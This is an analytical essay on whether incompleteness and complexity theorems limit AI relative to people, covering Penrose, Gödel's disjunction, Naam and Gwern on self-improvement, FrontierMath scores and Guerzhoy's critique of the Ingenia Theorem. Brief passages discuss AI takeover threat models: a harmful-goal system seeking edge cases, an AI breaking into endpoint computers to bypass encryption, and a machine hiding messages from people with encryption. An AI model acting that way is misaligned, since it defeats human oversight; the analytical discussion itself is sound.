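1. Suppose that F covers every method of mathematical proof open to people.
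2. Those methods are sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F with this supposition added as an axiom.
3. G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But the mathematician has just derived G(F′) from the supposition by human methods, and F′ contains both, so F′ should be able to prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so F does not cover every human method.

Penrose's mathematician does not have to inspect F to find out that it is consistent, as Lucas's does, because F's soundness follows from the supposition. Penrose's argument still assumes that human methods of proof are sound and that people may use their soundness inside a proof. According to Penrose, Chalmers objected that it is contradictory for any system of beliefs to know that it is sound. Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the system makes only claims of the form "this program never stops".

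Logicians have since tested Penrose's argument by stating its assumptions formally. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, used a system called DTK, in which truth can apply to statements about truth. He found that the argument is invalid in DTK, and that DTK can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind cannot be mechanised. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, showed that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He did construct a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but he considers the resulting argument implausible.

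Penrose also discusses an older objection, that mathematicians make mistakes and so may not be consistent. He replies that their errors can be corrected and that he is concerned with what people can perceive in principle. He grants that individual mathematicians, and perhaps the whole mathematical community, fall short of this ideal. But he asks how they could come close to an ideal that lies beyond computation if they were only computers.

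Even a simple program can do something similar. To guess whether other programs ever stop, it could run each one for a million steps and answer "never" for any still running. It will make mistakes, because no program answers all such questions correctly, but raising the limit to a billion steps can correct some of them without introducing new ones. Getting closer to a standard that no program can fully meet is therefore not evidence of an ability beyond what programs can do.

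The other objection is that human mathematicians might follow an algorithm that they could never recognise as sound. Penrose accepts that this is logically possible but thinks it very unlikely, because the algorithm would have to deal with subtle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and our remote ancestors gained nothing from being able to do that. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he believes is not computational. Someone who thinks the mind is a computer could accept most of this and say that selection favoured a general ability to learn, which is computational. Gödel's theorem does not help to choose between these accounts.

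Copeland points out that the argument may also prove too much. Turing described an oracle machine, a Turing machine with an added black box that answers questions no ordinary program can. Penrose acknowledged in *Shadows of the Mind* that his reasoning applies almost unchanged to oracle machines, and called the conclusion "rather alarming". If the argument worked, it would show that mathematicians are not ordinary computers, computers with a box that solves the halting problem, or computers with a still more powerful box. Penrose suggested that human understanding might differ from all of these without being stronger, but Copeland doubts that this would exempt it from the argument.

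### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded from his theorems that either no machine can match the human mind in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve, or both. He did not claim that the theorems alone prove the stronger conclusion that the mind is not a machine.

Koellner sets out the reasoning. Let K be the set of all arithmetical statements that an idealised human mathematician could prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the statements in K. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a truth φ that F does not prove, so φ is not in K. The negation of φ is false, so it is not in K either, which means that no human could prove or disprove φ.

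Gödel believed that people can in principle solve every mathematical problem, which would imply that the mind is not a machine. But he knew he had not proved this belief. Copeland calls the belief rationalistic optimism and identifies it as the extra premise the argument needs. In a 1972 note to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel wrote that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, without being able to prove that it was equivalent.

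William Reinhardt made this discussion precise with a formal theory that Koellner calls EAT. It combines arithmetic and a notion of truth with generous assumptions about K. For example, the idealised mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows from what they know. Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction within EAT. He and Timothy Carlson also worked out which claims about machines are compatible with the theory:

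| Claim | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the statements in K | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mathematician can prove that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which the idealised mathematician can prove this | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two rows differ as knowing that a lottery will have a winner differs from knowing who will win. Under EAT, an idealised mathematician could know that they were a machine but not which one. Koellner suggests that some people may have mistaken the impossibility in the last row for a proof that no such machine exists. He concludes that nobody can use the assumptions in EAT to prove that the mind surpasses every machine, and those assumptions seem to include everything Lucas and the early Penrose relied on.

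Koellner's results also concern an idealised mathematician who knows every truth of elementary logic. Most of these truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, so this mathematician could never serve as a human baseline. Even a proof that the idealised mathematician surpasses every machine would not show how actual mathematicians compare with actual computers.

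### What undecidability predicts about performance

A forecast that a program will match people at mathematics compares two scores, neither of which can be derived from the incompleteness theorem. A program can outdo people without settling every statement, since people do not settle every statement either. Suppose a test contains 100 statements to prove or disprove, and the median mathematician settles 40 while a program settles 70. The program's own Gödel sentence may be among the 30 it misses, but even if every mathematician gets that one right, the program is still far ahead.

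For most mathematical work, undecidability does not imply even this small advantage for people. Mathematicians usually take the axioms of ZFC, a standard set theory, as their foundation. If a statement has a proof from those axioms, a program that lists all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach it. This would usually take far too long in practice, so what matters is how quickly a person or program can find a proof. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former technology chief, therefore needs a premise about the difficulty of the search to support his claim that hard mathematics protects human work.

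The theorem also allows a machine that is sometimes wrong to answer every question, as a person can by guessing, but how often the machine is right has to be measured. Copeland quotes a 1948 report in which Turing said that a machine must sometimes fail to answer if its users will not tolerate "an occasional wrong result".

AI scores on FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, have risen quickly. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI score was about 5 per cent. In June 2026 it released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 in September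 2026. The corrections may explain part of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

These scores do not include a human baseline. FrontierMath problems generally require a definite answer that a computer can check, so a high score does not measure how many valid proofs a model wrote. Still, a forecaster who expected low scores because of Gödel's theorem would have been badly wrong. GPT-6 Astra's result does not conflict with the theorem, which never implied that a machine would fail to solve these problems.

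AI systems have done much worse on unsolved problems. Epoch also has a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best model solved two of them (3 per cent) within a fixed budget. No one had published a solution to any of these problems, so two is more than mathematicians had managed. But some open problems have received little attention, and the result does not show how a group of specialists would have done with the same budget.

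The newest results need more caution. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by a model it had not made public. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and they remain claims until mathematicians check them. Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what the manuscript claims, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

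## Computational hardness and performance against people

Searching through every possible proof usually takes far too long to be useful, and many practical tasks have the same difficulty. Given enough time, an airline's computer could find the best flight schedule by checking every possible one. Some writers have used theorems about such tasks to argue that machines cannot greatly outperform people.

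In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (2018), Myhrvold argued that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can "push forward the boundary of computationally hard problems" need not fear a lack of work. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used a similar argument in 2014 against the prediction that an AI would redesign itself until it was vastly more intelligent than people. He noted that chemists had trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s but still struggled to simulate molecules, because the computation required grows so steeply with the size of the problem.

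The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the missing premises of these arguments roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
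5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. AI will therefore have only small consequences in total.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false. Only the second is close to a theorem. The first and third are assumptions about which tasks matter and how agents compare, which are needed to connect the mathematics to real agents. The later premises are about rewards, which complexity theorists do not study.

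### Naam's arithmetic

As an illustration, Naam wrote that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure follows if an AI of intelligence I takes I² units of work to design and a designer of intelligence c can do c units. The designer can then reach I = √c, which for c = 2 is about 1.41, or 70 per cent of 2.

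Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 per cent as intelligent for almost no work. The units are also inconsistent, because by the same formula the human team, with c = 1, could have designed only an AI of intelligence 1, but Naam supposes that it built one of intelligence 2.

In a second post, Naam used a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, who assumed that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If difficulty still grows as the square of intelligence, the team, with intelligence 1, must be able to do 4 units of work. An AI of intelligence c can then do 4c units, so its successor has intelligence √(4c). The middle column of the table shows the results over several generations. The last column shows the results if computing power, and with it the work each designer can do, doubles after each generation.

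| Designer | Intelligence, fixed computing power | Intelligence, computing power doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 16 |

With fixed computing power, each AI is more intelligent than the last, but the gains shrink, and intelligence levels off at four times that of the whole team. Naam was right that growth levels off in this case, but people still would not keep up. Gwern makes the more general point that self-improvement would matter even if it stopped, provided it stopped well above the human level.

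Naam acknowledged that his charts left out the benefit of new hardware over time. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computing power, which counts more efficient algorithms as well as hardware, has been growing about tenfold a year, though they stress that the figure is very uncertain. The last column is still not a forecast, because nobody has measured intelligence in units like these or shown that the difficulty of designing it grows as the square.

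Naam bases his more recent case for scepticism on current data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Others read the evidence differently. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report in which the evaluation organisation METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic. Even Naam expects machines to be far better than people at chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming. Someone could share his doubts about a runaway process and still forecast that computers will overtake people at most kinds of work.

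### Typical inputs and near-optimal answers

The belief that NP-hard problems are intractable is equivalent to the assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. If this assumption is correct, no program can quickly solve the travelling salesperson problem for every set of cities.

A delivery company needs much less than this. It only has to plan routes on particular maps, and a route slightly longer than the shortest is good enough.

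Ordinary maps can be far easier to solve than the worst ones. Researchers have found the shortest route through up to 85,900 cities, according to Gwern. The number of possible routes through that many cities has more than 386,000 digits, so no computer could have compared them all. Their programs instead prove that whole groups of routes are too long without checking each one.

No known method is fast in every case at deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. But *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) notes that computers can test almost all pairs quickly. Naam's examples of hard problems included some cases of protein folding. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, later predicted the shapes of many proteins by learning from known structures, without simulating the physics exactly.

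Accepting a slightly worse answer makes even larger problems manageable. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest. On a trip of 1,000 kilometres, that would be a difference of at most 474 metres. They established this without knowing the shortest tour, by calculating a lower limit on the length of any tour and comparing theirs with it.

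These records have no human baseline, but a person who drew one leg of the route every second, without considering any alternatives, would need almost 24 hours for the 85,900-city tour and 22 days for the larger one.

Approximation does not always help. Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1976 that, if P ≠ NP and the distances can be any numbers, no fast program can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest. When only some pairs of N cities have a road between them, it is NP-hard to decide whether a round trip can visit each city once using only these roads. This question can be turned into a tour problem by giving every road a length of 1 and every missing road a length of more than 1,000N. If the round trip exists, its length is N, so a program that always came within, say, 1,000 times the shortest tour would have to avoid every missing road. Checking its tour for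 missing roads would therefore show whether the trip exists.

The theorem does not apply to ordinary driving distances, because going through a third city is never shorter than taking the shortest route between two cities. Anyone using a hardness result in a forecast therefore has to check which distances and what quality of answer it covers.

Performance on typical inputs is also a poor guide when someone chooses the inputs to cause trouble. The sorting method quicksort usually finishes sooner than another method, merge sort, but is slower in the worst case. An attacker who can send it the worst inputs can overload a server that uses it. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that researchers should plan for the worst case with advanced AI, because a system with harmful goals would seek out edge cases and a single failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to want safety guarantees,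 but not to expect machines to do worse than people, who also make mistakes on questions designed to trick them.

### Fixed sizes and unequal speeds

A hardness theorem, like the bound on comparisons for sorting cards, does not include how long each step takes, which matters when comparing a machine with a person.

Suppose a task of size N takes 2^N steps, and a person and a computer each have an hour. A person who takes one step a second completes 3,600 steps, enough for a task of size 11. A computer that takes a billion steps a second completes 3.6 × 10^12, enough for size 41. As Naam and Myhrvold would expect, making the computer a thousand times faster helps little, raising its limit only to size 51. But even the slower computer is 30 sizes ahead of the person. If the task takes N² steps instead, the person reaches size 60 and the slower computer reaches about 1.9 million. The third premise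 in Gwern's list, that the best agent is only slightly ahead, is therefore plausible for two similar computers but not for a computer and a person.

Some arguments for the opposite conclusion, that people and machines must be equally capable, ignore speed. One is that an AI could never think anything a person could not, because a person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program. In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, a commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who says they study complexity theory, suggests that an AI's reasoning might be comprehensible to people if it were slowed down by a factor of, say, a million. At that rate, a person would take 114 years to follow an hour of the machine's reasoning. The commenter also says that a person could beat a chess program given, for example, a million years to think, which no real game allows.

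Hardness theorems about board games also apply only when the board can be arbitrarily large. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in a version of chess on an N × N board takes time that grows exponentially with N. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for Go in 1983. These results do not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

But people play chess on an 8 × 8 board and Go on a 19 × 19 board, so each game has a fixed number of positions. A program could in principle look up the best move for each position in a table, and the theorems do not rule this out. Nobody could build such a table for Go, though, because the game has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions.

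*Learning to Play* (2026) describes how programs beat people at these games without playing perfectly. The programs look ahead from the current position and estimate which resulting positions are favourable. Some learn to make these estimates by playing against themselves, starting from scratch. Chess programs overtook the strongest people before that, through faster hardware and better search.

lazygraduatestudent doubts that even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy could work out who would win from a random Go position before the heat death of the universe. The commenter adds that an AI may not need to, and could be satisfied with "consistently crushing humans" at the game.

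Myhrvold's article mentions chess and Go as the most impressive achievements of AI so far. Gwern replies that these examples refute Myhrvold's argument, because the games are hard in the same way as the mathematical problems he expects to keep people in work. Myhrvold also makes an economic argument that does not depend on hardness. NASA employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists today than it employed human calculators in the 1960s, because better computers created more uses for such people. Because this argument is about the demand for human work, it might hold even in fields where machines outperform people, but it would need evidence about the labour market.

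### What follows from P ≠ NP

The theorems about chess and Go are unusual because they need no unproved assumption. Most claims that practical problems are hard rely on P ≠ NP or something stronger, as does the recent claim that learning to behave like a person is NP-hard.

Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, argues that P ≠ NP is very relevant to AI but has no bearing on differences between humans and machines, because it would limit all classical digital computers and plausibly human brains as well. To defeat humanity, he writes, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution. They would not have to solve every NP problem quickly.

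He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one. One reason is that a method can count as fast in theory and still be too slow to use. A method that takes N^100 steps on an input of size N would need more than 10^30 steps even when N = 2.

Complexity theorists also use a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method for solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the values. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of the hypothesis produced with AI systems, but these are not established results. Even a correct refutation would leave P ≠ NP open, because a running time can grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size and still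 more slowly than an exponential. If one of the refutations holds up, some hardness results would lose their support, but computers would not necessarily be able to plan delivery routes any faster.

Aaronson has his own doubts about the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he explains why he has not chosen to spend his life worrying about it. His main reason is that researchers cannot yet answer much easier questions that they would have to answer first. This is a judgement about the state of research, and he does not derive it from a hardness theorem.

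### What a small advantage is worth

The fourth premise, that the best agent's reward is only slightly greater when it is only slightly better than its rivals, holds for some tasks and fails for others. It holds for a lorry that saves about 1 per cent of its fuel by following a route 1 per cent shorter, but not for a runner who wins every race by being 1 per cent faster than everyone else.

Gwern gives a chess example using ratings from 2016. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had a peak Elo rating of about 2882, and Komodo had a rating of 3358. The usual formula gives Komodo's expected score per game:

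1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^−1.19) ≈ 0.94.

If draws are ignored, Komodo wins each game with probability 0.94. It wins a five-game match if it wins at least three games, and the probability of this is

0.94⁵ + 5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94³ × 0.06² ≈ 0.734 + 0.234 + 0.030 = 0.998.

Carlsen would therefore win about one game in 17 but only about one match in 500.

Because a draw counts as half a point, an expected score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88 games in every 100 and draws the other 12. Carlsen would then never win a match, and he would tie one only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the 476-point gap is only a rough guide to how Komodo would do against a person.

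Small advantages also accumulate within a single game. Gwern cites Choi and colleagues, who found in 2021 that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of win probability with each move. A program that lost half as much would gain about 0.6 points per move, or 30 points after 50 moves by simple addition.

The seventh premise, that if each AI has only small consequences then many AIs together do too, doesn't account for how easily people can copy software. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that an AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively within days or weeks. But he points out that the best chess program can run on millions of computers or more, while he suspects there are at most a few thousand very strong human players. Computers can therefore play far more high-quality chess in total than people can.

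Copying does not improve play in any individual game, though. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reports that running many AI agents in parallel often solves problems faster, but that the gains diminish quickly on harder problems. Copying may therefore matter much more for forecasts about the cost or volume of work than for forecasts about the hardest problem machines can solve.

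### Limits that apply to people too

lazygraduatestudent accepts the objections about typical inputs, speed and unproved assumptions, but thinks that Gwern goes too far. Many problems are hard both in theory and in practice, and they arise naturally. The commenter's examples include scheduling flights, proving theorems, finding bugs in programs and folding proteins. Airlines put a lot of effort into scheduling and probably still don't find the best schedule. The commenter expects computers to be better than people at these tasks while remaining far from perfect.

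A commenter writes, "See, if the task is hard, humans can't do it either." Gwern answers that this does not rule out Naam's argument, because if machines cannot solve harder problems than people can, the two might be equally powerful. But one can outperform the other even if neither can perform perfectly. Neither Magnus Carlsen nor the chess engine Komodo can play perfect chess, and Komodo is still much stronger.

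Long-range prediction has a limit of this kind, because small errors in measuring the present state of a chaotic system grow into large errors about its future. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times its original size. The forecast then lasts ten days, since 2^10 is 1,024. A forecaster whose instruments are a thousand times more accurate gets only ten more days. Faster computing does not remove this limit, because the missing information is about the present weather. Still, one forecaster can be well ahead of another, with forecasts that last 20 days instead of ten, even though neither can predict next year's weather.

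Gwern suggests that an AI might get around some of these limits by controlling a system it could not predict, an idea usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. lazygraduatestudent replies that some problems cannot be avoided this way. Working out perfect play in Go is hard because it takes so much calculation, and there is nothing unstable to control.

Cryptographers deliberately design ciphers to be hard to break. AES, a widely used encryption standard, has keys of at least 128 bits, so there are at least 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible keys. A machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try that many. A person testing one key a second would need about 10^31 years. The machine is 10^18 times faster, but neither could search all the keys in a useful amount of time.

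This calculation assumes that there is no shortcut, which nobody has proved. Cryptographers have no proof that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and such a proof would also establish that P ≠ NP. They rely instead on the failure of many experts to find a shortcut. That is good evidence, but a new method could still reveal one.

Gwern agrees that an AI could not find an AES key by trying every possibility. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency often got around encryption by breaking into the computers at either end. lazygraduatestudent answers that people could use simple devices with no other software and guard them physically. An AI would then need physical access to the devices, so it would not be all-powerful.

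The two agree about the mathematics but disagree about how well people would protect their equipment. Encryption can help people in a contest with a more capable machine, because reading a message is easy with the key and too hard without it. A machine could equally use encryption to hide its messages from people.

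## The claimed proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from data

A task can be easy with the right program but very hard to learn from examples, much as an encrypted message is easy to read only with the key. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn. They say that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI built in the next few decades is therefore extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind.

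Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, which means that a suitable program exists, but they claim that nobody can find it by machine learning. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve. He finds that surprisingly many are really about what the models can learn from a feasible amount of data, and he treats this proof as a prime example of that type.

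### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who receives examples of situations and of what people did in them. Each situation s is encoded as a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour b as a string of m binary digits. The examples come from a distribution D, which describes how people may behave in different situations. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people may display in situation s.

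Ingenia has to find a program that behaves roughly as people do. The program can be at most K digits long, where K represents the computer memory available. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and define it as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

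The left side is the probability that A's behaviour in a random situation is one that a person might display. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be. So ε(n) is how far A must beat chance, and δ(n) is how often Ingenia's method must find such an A. Both only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough.

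This is a very low standard. Suppose n is 100 and people might display 8 of 1,024 possible behaviours in each situation. A random choice is then human-like 0.78 per cent of the time. If ε(n) is 1/n², the program needs to reach only 0.79 per cent. If δ(n) is 1/n, Ingenia's method can fail 99 times in 100.

Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The program may also be fast to run, so any difficulty comes from finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for engineers who train systems on messy data from the internet.

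### Why finding a program can be hard

A shortage of examples need not be the obstacle. Suppose that the only possible behaviours are 0 and 1, and that some program of 1,000 binary digits gives the right one in every situation. There are about 2 × 10^301 programs of that length or shorter. If a program is wrong in at least a tenth of situations, the probability that it agrees with 7,000 random examples is at most 0.9^7000, or about 10^−320. The probability that even one program this inaccurate agrees with all of them is at most about 10^−19. So 7,000 examples are almost certainly enough to identify a program that is right at least nine times in ten.

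But trying the programs one by one could take 10^301 attempts. What matters is whether some faster method always works.

To show that none does, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a number k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x has n binary digits and y is a single digit. It also comes with a promise that one of these cases is true:

1. Some efficient program M of size at most k always gives the right answer: Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
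2. Every program M of size at most k does little better than guessing: Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n) above. If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by at most 1/2^100, or about 10^−30. The task is to say which case is true.

The two cases are so different that telling them apart might seem easy. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, from which it follows that this is intractable. They then argue that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance:

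1. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour, and set K equal to k. With two possible behaviours, chance is 1/2.
2. Run the learning method on samples. It returns a program.
3. Test the program on new samples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
5. If this program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program of size k or less does much better than guessing.

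In the first case, a perfect program exists, so each run of the learning method has a probability of at least δ(n) of returning a program that beats chance. If δ(n) is 1/100, the probability that at least one of 500 runs succeeds is about 99.3 per cent. If ε(n) is also 1/100, the successful program is right at least 51 per cent of the time. A million new samples are enough to detect this, because the measured score is typically off by only about 0.05 percentage points. In the second case, no run can return a program that clearly beats chance, because no such program exists within the size limit.

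The number of runs and samples grows only as a fixed power of n, so the whole procedure is fast if the learning method is fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, no fast learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this conclusion the Ingenia Theorem.

P ≠ NP is not enough to support this theorem, because the procedure uses random samples and occasionally gives the wrong answer. Guerzhoy names the further assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions are hard even for programs that make random choices and may sometimes be wrong. This assumption implies P ≠ NP. Computer scientists widely believe it too, but nobody has proved it.

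### Decoys and inevitability

Engineers produce today's AI systems either with fast methods or by stopping slow methods early. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that these systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning and so do not even approximately reproduce human behaviour. They call such systems "decoys" and argue that no amount of improvement will help much, and that the systems will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies of language and speech recognition in which AI systems looked human-like until researchers tested them more strictly.

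They extend the conclusion to individual capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each already has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also reject building a mind piece by piece. If someone could quickly model every capacity and quickly join the models, that would be a fast way to model the whole mind, which they say the theorem rules out. But this second argument shows only that either modelling the parts or joining them must be slow, so it does not on its own rule out building a human-like model of language.

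Much of the paper is about how to study minds. Van Rooij and colleagues argue against "makeism", the view that researchers can explain cognition by building it. They think computer science is more useful for testing theories than for building minds. For example, a researcher can show mathematically, without building an artificial reasoner, that a theory of reasoning would require more computation than any brain could do and therefore needs revision.

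They also use the theorem against people who say that human-like AI is inevitable. They argue that building such an AI is a search through possible programs, so people who say the search is bound to succeed must prove that a fast enough search method exists and that they themselves have it. Since the Ingenia Theorem rules out any such method, they conclude that the claim of inevitability is false.

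They are right that impressive progress does not make a result inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. But forecasters do not need a proof that a method will work, and nobody had one for AlphaFold 2. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone proves that one is possible.

Most forecasts do not claim that human-like AI is inevitable. Someone who gives it a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 already accepts a 40 per cent chance that it won't. To show that this forecast is wrong, van Rooij and colleagues need their stronger claim that success within a few decades is "astronomically unlikely". That claim holds only if the theorem applies to actual human behaviour.

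### One distribution or every distribution

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy argues that the claimed proof does not apply. He first released this critique in 2024, and his later paper lists it as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the proof.

Guerzhoy's main objection is that D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D describes how people behave, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. So the learning method must work on every distribution that a program can sample from quickly. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues state in their appendix that the method works "regardless of the distribution D".

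A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on those other distributions. For example, it might learn to hold conversations but be unable to learn an artificial code made for a mathematical proof. Plugging this method into the reduction would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the reduction does not rule out such a method.

Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The proof uses no facts about people, so someone could replace human behaviour with the labelling of ImageNet pictures and leave the mathematics unchanged. The result would be a proof that nobody can train a program to label these pictures, although researchers did so in 2012.

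Guerzhoy's other example works for pictures of any size, so it avoids the objection that ImageNet is a single task of limited size, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. The task is to learn which pictures have an average brightness below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can calculate the average for each example and then try each whole-number threshold, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. The same proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

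A defender could say that human behaviour is far more complicated than brightness. That is true, but the proof doesn't use the difference.

Guerzhoy accepts that the theorem can be proved if D can be any distribution that a program can sample quickly. The theorem would then mean that some functions are easy to compute but cannot be learned efficiently from examples, a fact the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had already made well known in the 1980s. One possible example is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input and is meant to be hard to reverse. Nobody has shown that human behaviour has this kind of structure.

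He compares the paper's reasoning to saying that a particular satisfiability problem must be hard because satisfiability problems in general are NP-hard. 3-SAT is one kind of satisfiability problem, but some lists of conditions are easy to deal with, such as this one:

- p or q is true.
- p is false or q is true.
- q is false or r is true.

If q were false, the first condition would require p to be true and the second would require it to be false. So q is true, and the third condition then requires r to be true. Because each condition involves only two values, ruling out one option forces the other. A program can follow these consequences quickly even when the list is very long. Showing that a particular problem is hard would require looking at its conditions.

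Calling any single target intractable is also a problem. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. If that program fitted within K digits, a "learning method" that ignored the examples and printed it would solve AI-by-Learning immediately. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but if D is fixed as human behaviour, the claim that no fast method can exist is false on the paper's own assumptions. NP-hardness does not settle whether people can find a good method.

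Another problem with the definition's low standard is that a program can beat chance by replying "i do not know" to everything. Suppose that people might give this reply in 1 per cent of situations, and that a reply can contain up to 20 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space. There are more than 10^28 possible replies. Even if a million of them were suitable in each situation, a random reply would be suitable less than once in 10^22 attempts, while the program's reply would be suitable about once in 100. The program would still beat chance in longer conversations, as long as people sometimes said that they did not know.

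Nobody would call this program human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set a low standard, because if it can't be met, no higher standard can be either. But the low standard is easy to meet for at least some kinds of real human behaviour. Higher standards may be much harder to meet, but the theorem gives no reason to think so once the low one has been met.

The same confusion affects the claim that Ingenia's problem is a lower bound on the real one. Perfect data and free choice of method make the problem easier than real engineering, but requiring the method to work for every distribution makes it harder. Guerzhoy concludes that the result is not a bound on the difficulty of learning from human data, because nobody has shown that these changes make the problem easier overall.

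### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-like behaviour. He allows that someone could repair the proof, but thinks there are serious barriers.

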